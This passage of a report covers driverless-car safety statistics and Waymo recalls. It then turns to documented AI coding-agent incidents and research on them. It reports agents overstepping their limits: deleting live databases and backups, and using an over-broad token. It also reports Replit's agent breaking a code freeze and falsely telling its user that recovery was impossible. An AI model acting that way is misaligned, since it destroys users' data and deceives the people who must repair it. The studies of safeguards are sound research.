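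The main difficulty was that people and companies report different things. Until June 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, required driverless-car companies to report any physical contact, however slight. People don't tell the police about more than half of their crashes. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

1. They merged duplicate reports from all the companies, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
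2. They removed incidents that were not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving. They also dropped two with incomplete descriptions, which left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159.
4. They took the 64 of these that involved a Waymo with no human driver and compared their rate with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

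The third step depends on judgement, but police involvement provides a rough check. Police had some involvement in 68% of the incidents marked yes, 42% of those marked maybe and 16% of those marked no. Counting every incident with police involvement would have given about 180 incidents across all companies instead of 159, so the judgements probably did not decide the result.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean that the two rates were equal:

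| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All types** | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| **Hit the vehicle in front** | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| **Hit from behind** | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| **Side-on or at an angle** | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| **Only one vehicle involved** | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| **Involved a pedestrian** | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
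| **Involved a cyclist** | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The width of each interval depends almost entirely on the number of Waymo crashes, *k*, because the human totals are so large that they add very little uncertainty. A good approximation is

**interval ≈ ratio × e^(±1.96/√*k*)**

With 64 crashes, the true ratio could be about 1.3 times higher or lower than the estimate, but with only three crashes it could be three times higher or lower. The study therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars did better or worse around cyclists than human drivers.

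The main peer-reviewed comparison is by Waymo's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles. The company's hub now applies the same methods to all 271.3 million:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
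| **Airbag inflated in any vehicle** | About 437 | About 80 | −82% |
| **Serious injury or death** | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| **Pedestrian injured** | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| **Cyclist injured** | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| **Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection** | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| **Injury in a rear-end crash** | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The extra miles make the result for cyclists much clearer than in the IIHS study. The 95% figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, so by the approximation above, the true reduction could be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

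### How much depends on the human baseline

Waymo builds its baseline for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the count of injury crashes involving human drivers, assuming that 32% go unreported.

These choices matter much more in some cities than in others. In Phoenix, Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles. Adding unreported crashes raises the rate to 1.96, almost the same as Waymo's baseline of 1.95. In San Francisco, the same adjustment raises the rate from 1.27 to 1.87, but Waymo's baseline is 6.71.

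Most of the gap in San Francisco presumably comes from geography. The IIHS figure covers a wide urban area, while Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars drive most. Against the lower baseline, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would be about 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. The higher baseline is probably a fairer comparison for driving in the city centre, but it comes from a model Waymo chose. Waymo has fewer injury crashes by either measure, but the size of its advantage in San Francisco is uncertain.

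A driverless-car company counts every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so the right comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing the number of crashes, rather than the number of vehicles in them, by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

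### Too few deaths to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison of fatal crashes because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful one. Their total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which assumed that nobody died. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. Cars with that rate would still have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance, so even a count of two would be weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

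A dispute in January 2026 shows how easily such small numbers can mislead. David Zipper published *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* in Bloomberg (Zipper, 2026). The online magazine The Argument replied with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, which accused him of two errors. It said he had read 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles as one death every 123 million miles, when it is one every 80 million. It also said he had compared human deaths per mile with the number of fatal crashes in which a Waymo was present, which repeats the mistake about crashes and vehicles.

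By that time, a Waymo had been present at two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of vehicles at a traffic light, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed the rider. It was not clear that a Waymo had contributed to either death.

The Argument agreed that deaths were too rare to settle the question, so it used serious injuries and airbag deployments instead. These are a better guide to deaths than minor injuries, but still an indirect one.

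### Objections to the record

One objection is that Waymo's cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashes involved a car with nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates how much this matters across all the companies that report to NHTSA. Among crashes above a set level of severity, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving a driverless car and 66% of those involving a human-driven one. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars explained about 42% of the 38-point gap.

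That figure measures injuries per crash, so it can't be subtracted from Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes per mile. Airbags provide a better test because they inflate whether or not anyone is in the Waymo, and crashes with an inflated airbag are also 82% rarer. Empty cars probably make the injury figures look somewhat too good, but they can't account for most of the reduction.

Other critics, including Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site about safer streets, think the human average is too low a standard. The average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not make a car safe. Nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The closest substitute is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which compared Waymo with people driving recent car models. Waymo,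 which worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injury.

Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, rejects the claim. By Waymo's count, its cars have had about one serious or fatal crash every 90 million miles. The safest human baseline on Waymo's hub, for Phoenix, is one every 10 million miles. New York's for-hire drivers would have to be at least nine times safer than the Phoenix baseline for the claim to hold, so the two sides are probably counting different things.

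This kind of confusion is common because companies and researchers use different methods. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that no common standard exists for comparing safety claims. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place. They think reading crash descriptions by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

Pooling different versions of the software is a harder problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, Koopman (2023) told San Francisco officials that proving safety would take over 100 million miles. Each company had driven about 5 million in the city at the time. Waymo has since passed 100 million, but its total combines many releases. The company replies that researchers usually pool versions when they study safety technology, and that it checks each release separately before using it. Even so, the pooled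 record is weaker evidence about the newest release than about past performance.

### Other companies

Waymo's record does not apply to other driverless cars. Cruise, which General Motors owned, had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample that a reasonable person might have reported. Cruise ran a smaller service than Waymo for a shorter time, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate because they had no mileage data for it.

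There is even less evidence on Tesla. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions a NHTSA investigation into Tesla's self-driving technology that followed 58 incident reports, but that count can't be judged without knowing how many miles the cars drove. Much of Tesla's mileage also comes from private cars whose drivers must supervise the software, and Bainbridge doubted that people could do this reliably. A crash rate for these cars would measure the driver and the software together. Timothy Lee, a journalist who regularly reviews Waymo's crash reports, told The Argument that Waymo was clearly more transparent than Tesla.

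### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless car is designed for a particular operating domain, which may exclude certain roads or weather. If it leaves that domain, or something goes wrong, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually slowing down and stopping, preferably out of the way of traffic. It may also contact remote assistance, where a person looks at the situation and gives the car more information while the software keeps driving. This differs from remote operation, in which a person steers from a distance, though NHTSA puts both in one category in its crash data.

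A fallback manoeuvre can cause harm if it is based on a wrong assessment of the situation. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her. The Cruise car then began to pull over and dragged her, probably adding to her injuries. Leaving the lane is sensible after most collisions, but it was wrong here because a person was trapped by the car.

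Cruise stopped driverless operations the same month. According to The Argument, the company had also lied to regulators about what happened.

Driverless cars can also cause problems by stopping in the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the street. A single stopped car is a nuisance, but an outage affects every car in the area, and remote staff may not be able to respond quickly if many need help at once.

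The crash statistics include only part of this harm. Waymo counts a collision if another vehicle runs into one of its stationary cars, but it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records do not list untouched vehicles. The statistics would therefore omit a crash in which a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit somebody else, and they would also omit a Waymo blocking an ambulance.

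Jang's data suggest that driverless cars often cannot drive away after a crash. Only the driverless car needed towing in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle did in 159. Jang attributes this to companies towing any car that can't resume driving by itself, even after a minor knock. A person with a cracked sensor or a dented bumper would usually drive home. Damage is unlikely to explain the difference, since the driverless car was usually the one hit.

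The statistics also don't measure how much the cars rely on remote staff. Waymo says that an outside auditor found its programme in line with good industry practice. One reader of The Argument's article pointed out that the public does not know how often the cars need help. That information matters for predicting what would happen if the fleet grew faster than the staff, though it doesn't change the past crash rate.

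### One fault in every car

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 kept changing its classification of her. A system that keeps reclassifying an object as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else will also have trouble predicting where the object will go. A person sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency but did not prevent the crash. Uber had one test car on that road, but in a commercial fleet the same fault would be in thousands of cars at once.

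Two Waymo cars hit the same towed truck, one after the other, much as NATS's two systems both stopped at the same flight plan. Waymo recalled the software.

In a recall of this kind, the cars stay on the road while the company files a notice with NHTSA and sends out an update. Since Waymo owns its cars, it doesn't have to wait for thousands of customers to visit a garage.

Waymo's flooded-road recall of 2026 shows how quickly a company can respond to a defect across its fleet. On 20 April, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), NHTSA's notice covered 3,791 cars and estimated that all of them had the defect. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and changed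 its maps on the day of the incident, and every car received the interim update.

That update narrowed the operating domain so that the cars would be less likely to encounter a flood, but it did not enable them to handle one. Narrowing the domain is often the quickest way to fix a driverless car, and it can work well if the company can tell in advance where the danger will be.

### The school buses

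American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving round a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Austin's school district then documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, but nobody was hurt.

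NHTSA thought there had probably been other violations, since Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week. The reported ones came from people who happened to have a camera or a reason to check.

Waymo found a software fault that had contributed to the violations. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that, according to Waymo's chief safety officer, updates in place by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. According to BGR, Austin officials counted at least five violations after Waymo said the problem was fixed. The school district wanted the cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo formally recalled the software in December.

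In November 2026 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to check whether the repair had worked. It covers 2,895 cars and will also examine what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said most of the known incidents happened after November 2025, when every car already had the new software. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating separately, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

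This shows that the update did not remove the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Suppose the update halved the number of violations per mile and the cars then drove three times as far as before. Sixty per cent of all violations would still come after the update. People were also watching more closely by then. To judge the update, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the cars met, and how often the cars failed to wait, both before and after it.

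Waymo responds that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations lead to citations only if someone notices them. Checking the claim that Waymo's cars are better than human drivers also requires the human violation rate in the same situation, which the crash statistics do not include.

### The recalls of 2026

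Waymo's recalls since the end of 2025 involve situations that are unusual but hardly unforeseeable:

| Recall | What the cars did | How Waymo responded |
|---|---|---|
| **December 2025** | Passed stopped school buses | Updated the software |
| **Spring 2026** | Slowed for floodwater without stopping | Tightened weather limits and changed maps |
| **June 2026** | Entered freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic | Kept the cars off freeways |
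| **November 2026** | Continued along closed freeway lanes | Kept the cars off freeways |
| **November 2026** | Had trouble with police officers directing traffic | Updated the software |

The June recall covered 3,871 cars and followed at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). Waymo had already restricted freeway driving in May. It must have resumed later, because California barred its cars from the state's freeways in November after they entered active construction zones. The company then stopped using freeways nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from driving in closed lanes and was still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

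The recall about police officers followed a collision. A Waymo was obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. A person would normally assume the officer was still there. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, too recently for anyone to know whether it works.

The recalls have a mixed record. Restricting where the cars drive stops the failure at once, but only while the restriction lasts. Sending a repair to every car is much easier than knowing that the repair is correct. The update meant to correct the cars' behaviour around school buses reached the whole fleet quickly, but violations continued.

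The crash rates above exclude the freeway incidents because Waymo's hub covers only ordinary streets. Its cars have not yet driven far enough on freeways for a comparison. The rates also exclude the school-bus violations, because they count only collisions and these were near misses.

### How a safer driver can make stranger mistakes

Software does not get drunk or look at a phone, and Waymo programs its cars to keep to the speed limit. This prevents many ordinary crashes, including nearly all the injury crashes that human drivers would be expected to have at intersections. The reduction is large enough to outweigh some new kinds of failure. If Waymo's cars had caused another 100 injury crashes of a kind no person would cause, they would still have had 72% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

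The Argument makes a similar point about Zipper's examples of cars that drove into floodwater or through a police operation. It notes that people drive into floodwater too, and asks how often such incidents happen compared with the crashes that the cars avoid, which is the right question for judging total harm so far.

Some incidents that get attention resemble ordinary traffic accidents. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. The child had minor injuries. Waymo says its car braked from 17 mph to under 6 before the impact and that an attentive person would have hit the child harder. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are still investigating, so for now that comparison is only the company's claim.

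Waymo's cars almost never run into the vehicle in front, yet they repeatedly passed school buses illegally. A person who drives past a flashing stop arm with a child in the road is probably careless in other ways, and a licensing authority would be right to worry. The same inference fails for software. The violations didn't show that Waymo's cars drove badly elsewhere, just as their skill in traffic didn't predict what they would do at a stop arm.

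A flood or a power cut could also expose the same weakness in hundreds of Waymo's cars on one afternoon, whereas human drivers make their worst mistakes at different times and places.

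## What case reports show about AI agents

Waymo publishes its cars' mileage, but nobody has a comparable count of the tasks AI agents carry out. Most evidence about agents' accidents therefore comes from reports of single cases. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of events involving agents and warned that such a collection can't show how often agents fail.

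The reports also contain errors. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) checked 253 of them against more detailed sources and corrected 76, usually because a number, date or model name was wrong. A separate headline blamed an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Four cases are better documented because someone directly involved in each has described it publicly.

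### DataTalks.Club

On 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. About an hour after he started, the agent deleted a different service, the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work.

The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a list of everything it manages, called a state file. Grigorev had let the agent run Terraform commands itself, and he gives the sequence in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*:

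1. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the new website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform. The agent had advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore assumed that nothing existed yet and began creating everything again.
3. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
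4. He fetched the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one by one and announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and did not stop it.

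The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had to buy a faster support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill.

Grigorev blames himself for the incident because he let the agent run commands he should have reviewed. Fortune (2026) also traces it to a setup mistake on his new laptop. But the agent made a serious mistake too. It swapped the state files and then ran a command that deletes everything, although the job involved only the duplicates.

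### Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent many times to change nothing without permission, but it ran commands that deleted his live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025).

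The agent had access to the live database because Replit did not yet give each app a separate development database. The trigger for the deletion is less clear. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also falsely told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. SFist (2025) reports that the database was recovered. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature that covered databases. SaaStr replies that the agent had no access to the documentation on backups, so it could not direct users to the right tool. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) still describes the loss as permanent.

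Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Within days the company began separating development databases from live ones. Masad also promised a chat-only mode in which the agent cannot change anything, according to HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners with Read-Only Mode*. Lemkin had given the freeze only as an instruction in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it.

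### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups. The founder, Jer Crane, said this took nine seconds.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that an AI agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix the problem itself with an access token that was created for a narrow purpose but gave broad control over the company's account with Railway, its cloud provider. A single command deleted a storage volume that also held the backups, and Railway's system did not require confirmation.

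PocketOS's car-rental customers lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The newest remaining restore point was months old. When Techzine wrote about the case, PocketOS had not been able to recover all the data from those months.

Accounts differ on what the agent had been asked to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says that it misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. But the same article quotes the agent's message to Crane, in which it said that nobody had asked it to delete anything and that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment. The message fits Techzine's version better, though the agent wrote it after the event. Crane blamed both the agent and the wider industry, which he said was connecting agents to live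 systems faster than it was building safeguards.

### Amazon

In December 2025 a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Reuters repeated the newspaper's claim that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

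Amazon calls the cause "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says AI was not to blame. It says the fault affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

The two accounts are compatible, because Kiro could have chosen to delete the environment and the engineer's role could have allowed it. Amazon is right that any tool can do damage with an overly broad role, but that doesn't show that an engineer working without Kiro would have deleted the environment.

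Outsiders can't check the sequence of commands or how Amazon restored the service. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that Amazon never published its internal report and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. Those people also described a second outage. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected its cloud business "entirely false", but according to The Decoder, it also told reporters that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing cloud service. The statement to reporters suggests that a second incident did occur.

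### The agent's mistake and its access

In each case, a mistake by the agent became costly because of the access it had:

| Case | The agent's mistake | The access that made it costly |
|---|---|---|
| **DataTalks.Club** | Swapped the state files, then deleted everything listed | Free use of Terraform on a setup that two services shared |
| **Replit** | Changed the database during a freeze, then gave false advice about recovery | Credentials for the live database |
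| **PocketOS** | Guessed that a deletion would affect only the staging environment | A token with power over live data and backups |
| **Amazon** | Reportedly chose to delete a working environment | An engineer's role with excessive permissions |

Wang and colleagues tried to test such explanations by using AI agents to rebuild 96 reported incidents as offline simulations. Nearly every simulation had a control version meant to differ only in the hazard blamed in the report. Five current models attempted the task in both versions, and ordinary code checked whether they had caused harm. In the 48 simulations without an attacker, the models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it.

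In the Replit simulation, the agent has to fix a bug in an app whose tests use the live database. Running the tests wipes the data, and the models ran them in about half of the sessions. They never lost the data when the tests used a temporary database. This suggests that the shared database was a cause, although the researchers had to fill in details that the public reports left out. Two commercial products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, asked for permission and deleted nothing in six runs of the simulation.

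Simulations of the DataTalks.Club and Amazon deletions were less informative. In the versions set in cloud operations, no model repeated the harm, even after the researchers adjusted the simulations and tried older models. The reports give few details about the conversation and tool outputs before the harmful command, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the reports.

Across all the simulations, differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between the five models explained only 2%. The agent's surroundings therefore seem to matter much more than which current model is used. The model still matters when the comparison includes older or weaker ones, which caused harm in 23 simulations that none of the five had failed.

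The agents also had trouble recognising danger. Wang and colleagues examined 164 harmful sessions with two of the models. In 64 of them, a tool's output had shown the hazard before the harm occurred, but the agent acted without first describing it as a danger.

### What also happens without AI

Excessive permissions contributed to all four accidents. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 62 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use had no attacker. The most common causes among the 72 were actions on the wrong target (23 incidents) and powerful actions that nobody had to approve (21 incidents).

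Poor separation between systems was another common problem. Replit's agent worked directly on live data, DataTalks.Club shared a setup with an unrelated website, and PocketOS's token worked outside the staging environment. Agents also broke instructions that nothing enforced. Replit's agent made changes during a freeze Lemkin had declared, and PocketOS's agent broke a rule against destructive commands, then quoted the rule afterward.

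Speed mattered most at PocketOS, where nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. It mattered less at DataTalks.Club, because Grigorev read the agent's plan and let it continue. Damage can also build up slowly. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a coding assistant that deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that did not work.

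All of these conditions also occur without AI agents. Amazon blamed another of its cloud outages on a bug in automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The British flight-planning system also failed too fast for anyone to intervene, after no one had checked a written requirement. Its backup had the same weakness as the main system, much as PocketOS's backups were on the same volume as its database.

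An ordinary script with excessive permissions runs the commands its author wrote, even if they are wrong, but an agent with the same permissions may choose a destructive command that no person wrote or requested. Excess permissions that were harmless for years can therefore become dangerous when an agent starts using them. An agent can also mislead the people trying to repair the damage, as Replit's agent did.

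### Evidence for permissions and confirmation

Wang and colleagues tested limits outside the model, such as restricted credentials, lists of permitted actions and spending caps. Across the five models, harm occurred in 26 of 730 sessions, or about 4%. This rate is encouraging, but it combines several kinds of limit and includes simulations with attackers, so it doesn't measure how much narrow permissions alone would reduce accidents. The best argument for narrow permissions is still that they prevent an agent from deleting data outside its access.

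When a simulated user had to confirm actions, the models caused no harm in 135 sessions. However, each model's 27 sessions included three runs per condition, so the result covers only about nine different situations. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, also finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any safeguard (94 of 234), although the two sets of tasks were not the same.

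The simulated user approved only actions that the task required. Real users are less reliable, as when Grigorev could have stopped "terraform destroy" but thought it looked sensible. People who must approve dozens of harmless commands may also stop reading them, for the same reasons that Bainbridge doubted people could keep watching a display where almost nothing happens.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that the product around a model affects how often an agent exceeds its authority. The researchers gave agents 500 harmless requests, such as tidying a folder that also contained the only copy of some live passwords, and recorded whether the agents did more than the user had authorized. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, exceeded its authority in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI did so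 in 5.4% to 27.7%. The rate for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products. Because the researchers chose requests that tempt an agent to go too far, these rates don't show how often agents do so in ordinary work.

### Evidence for instructions and warnings

In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the request listed what it was allowed to do, but went beyond it in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that list. Wang and colleagues found that restating a rule was much less effective than listing permissions. In the simulations where models failed most often, they still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions after the user restated the rule.

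These results may differ because the two kinds of instruction require different knowledge. An agent can follow a list of files it may delete without understanding the rest of the system. But to obey a rule against changing live data, it has to know that running a test will change that data.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried adding a warning to each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence. This reduced the share of sessions with harm from between 85% and 98% to 1 in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at most 62% for the other models. The method works only for hazards that someone already knows about, and a person who knew that the tests would erase the live database could simply run them on a different database.

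### Evidence for backups and staged release

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Of the reports that made clear whether people could recover their data, 40% described at least some permanent loss. People may be more likely to report a deletion they could not undo, so the share among all deletions could be lower.

The DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases show why a backup has to survive the command that deletes the original. Grigorev now keeps some backups outside Terraform's control, and every night he restores one and checks that the database works. Replit now lets users restore a live database to any second in the past seven days. Such measures limit the damage whether an agent, a script or an engineer deletes the data, but they don't undo a payment or make leaked passwords secret again.

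There is much less evidence for staged release, in which a change first reaches a small or separate part of a system. Grigorev had planned to put the new version of his website on a subdomain before switching the main site. This would have limited the harm from a faulty website, but not from a command that deleted something else. PocketOS's agent was already working in a staging environment. Staging therefore protects the live system only if the agent's permissions are narrow enough to keep it from reaching that system by another route. Amazon responded to its outage by requiring a second person to review access to live systems, but it has not published results.

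### Whether an agent's unauthorized act is an accident

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached outside systems without authorization, according to the AI Incident Database. No person is known to have intended harm, so these cases count as accidents if "nobody involved" in the definition refers only to people. Negligence by the companies would not change that.

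AI agent incidents are harder to class as accidents than the stuck relief valve at Three Mile Island because the agents, unlike the valve, were pursuing assigned tasks and choosing actions that seemed likely to complete them. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which it says agents "deliberately acted against their users' intentions". It found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of them. If the agents knew that they were causing harm, Shah and colleagues would class these cases as misalignment, not mistakes.

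It is hard to establish what an agent knew. METR, which used an AI model to grade the severity of the incidents, says that limited public information made many of them harder to interpret. A false statement also does not prove deception. When Replit's agent said that recovery was impossible, it may have been hiding its mistake or guessing wrongly about a product whose documentation it could not read.

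"Accident" is a reasonable word for harm that no person wanted, but it can lead engineers to choose the wrong safeguards. Unlike random noise, an agent that meets an obstacle may look for another way to finish its task, as PocketOS's agent did when its credentials failed. A safeguard that would have stopped the last failure might therefore not stop the next one, so engineers have reason to test safeguards as they would against an intruder, even when no person is attacking.

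Investigators can explain most of what happened at DataTalks.Club from the commands and the state file. But if an agent has worked around a restriction, investigators also need to know whether it would do so again under slightly different conditions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

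## How well accident theories fit AI systems

Rerunning a model can show how one agent tends to behave, but Perrow focused more on how the parts of a system affect each other and how quickly trouble spreads between them. He had nuclear and chemical plants in mind, and whether his theory also fits AI depends largely on what people connect a model to.

### Three AI systems on Perrow's grid

A chatbot that answers one person is loosely coupled, because the person can ask again or check the answer elsewhere, and nothing happens until they act on it. Its complexity is harder to classify. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, call current AI highly complex because nobody can trace how a large model reaches its output. But in Perrow's theory, complexity means unexpected interactions between parts, and a chatbot without tools is a single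 opaque part in a simple system. If it gave a wrong drug dose and somebody died, that would be a component failure.

A driverless car is tightly coupled to the traffic around it, because braking half a second late can cause a crash. But two cars on different streets barely affect each other, so a fleet is usually a collection of separate systems running the same software. The fleet belongs in the tightly coupled row, and moves towards the complex column when something such as a software fault or a power cut affects many cars at once.

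Agents that share tools and data best fit the category that normal accident theory treats as most dangerous, systems with complex interactions and tight coupling. A change one agent makes to a file may alter what ten others do next, and nobody can list these connections in advance because the agents choose their own steps. Coupling is tight if the agents can write to live data without approval, and looser if each works on its own copy and a person merges the results.

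Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, adapted Perrow's grid into a table of ratings for the risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

With the placements above, the chatbot rates as low or medium risk, the fleet as high and the agents as catastrophic. These labels are rough, don't include probabilities and depend on what the analyst can imagine. Williams and Yampolskiy tried their method on a robot vacuum cleaner, rated its movement a medium risk and put the worst damage at about $200. After they wrote this, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

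### The case that AI is prone to normal accidents

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that many uses of AI may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. One reason is opacity, since operators may not know whether a sensor, the training data or a malicious input caused a system built on a neural network to fail. Maas also pointed out that people may not know what a near miss looks like. Radar shows when two aircraft pass too close together, but there may be no record that a model almost took a harmful action.

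Bianchi and colleagues add that AI systems have lost some of their internal checkpoints. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each one before the next began. A single network now does the whole job, so engineers can no longer catch an early error partway through.

Speed is another reason. Williams and Yampolskiy list four things that decide whether a person can step in before an accident:

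- how long the AI's output takes to have an effect;
- whether operators can see the relevant state of the system;
- how often and how closely they look;
- whether they can correct the problem once they find it.

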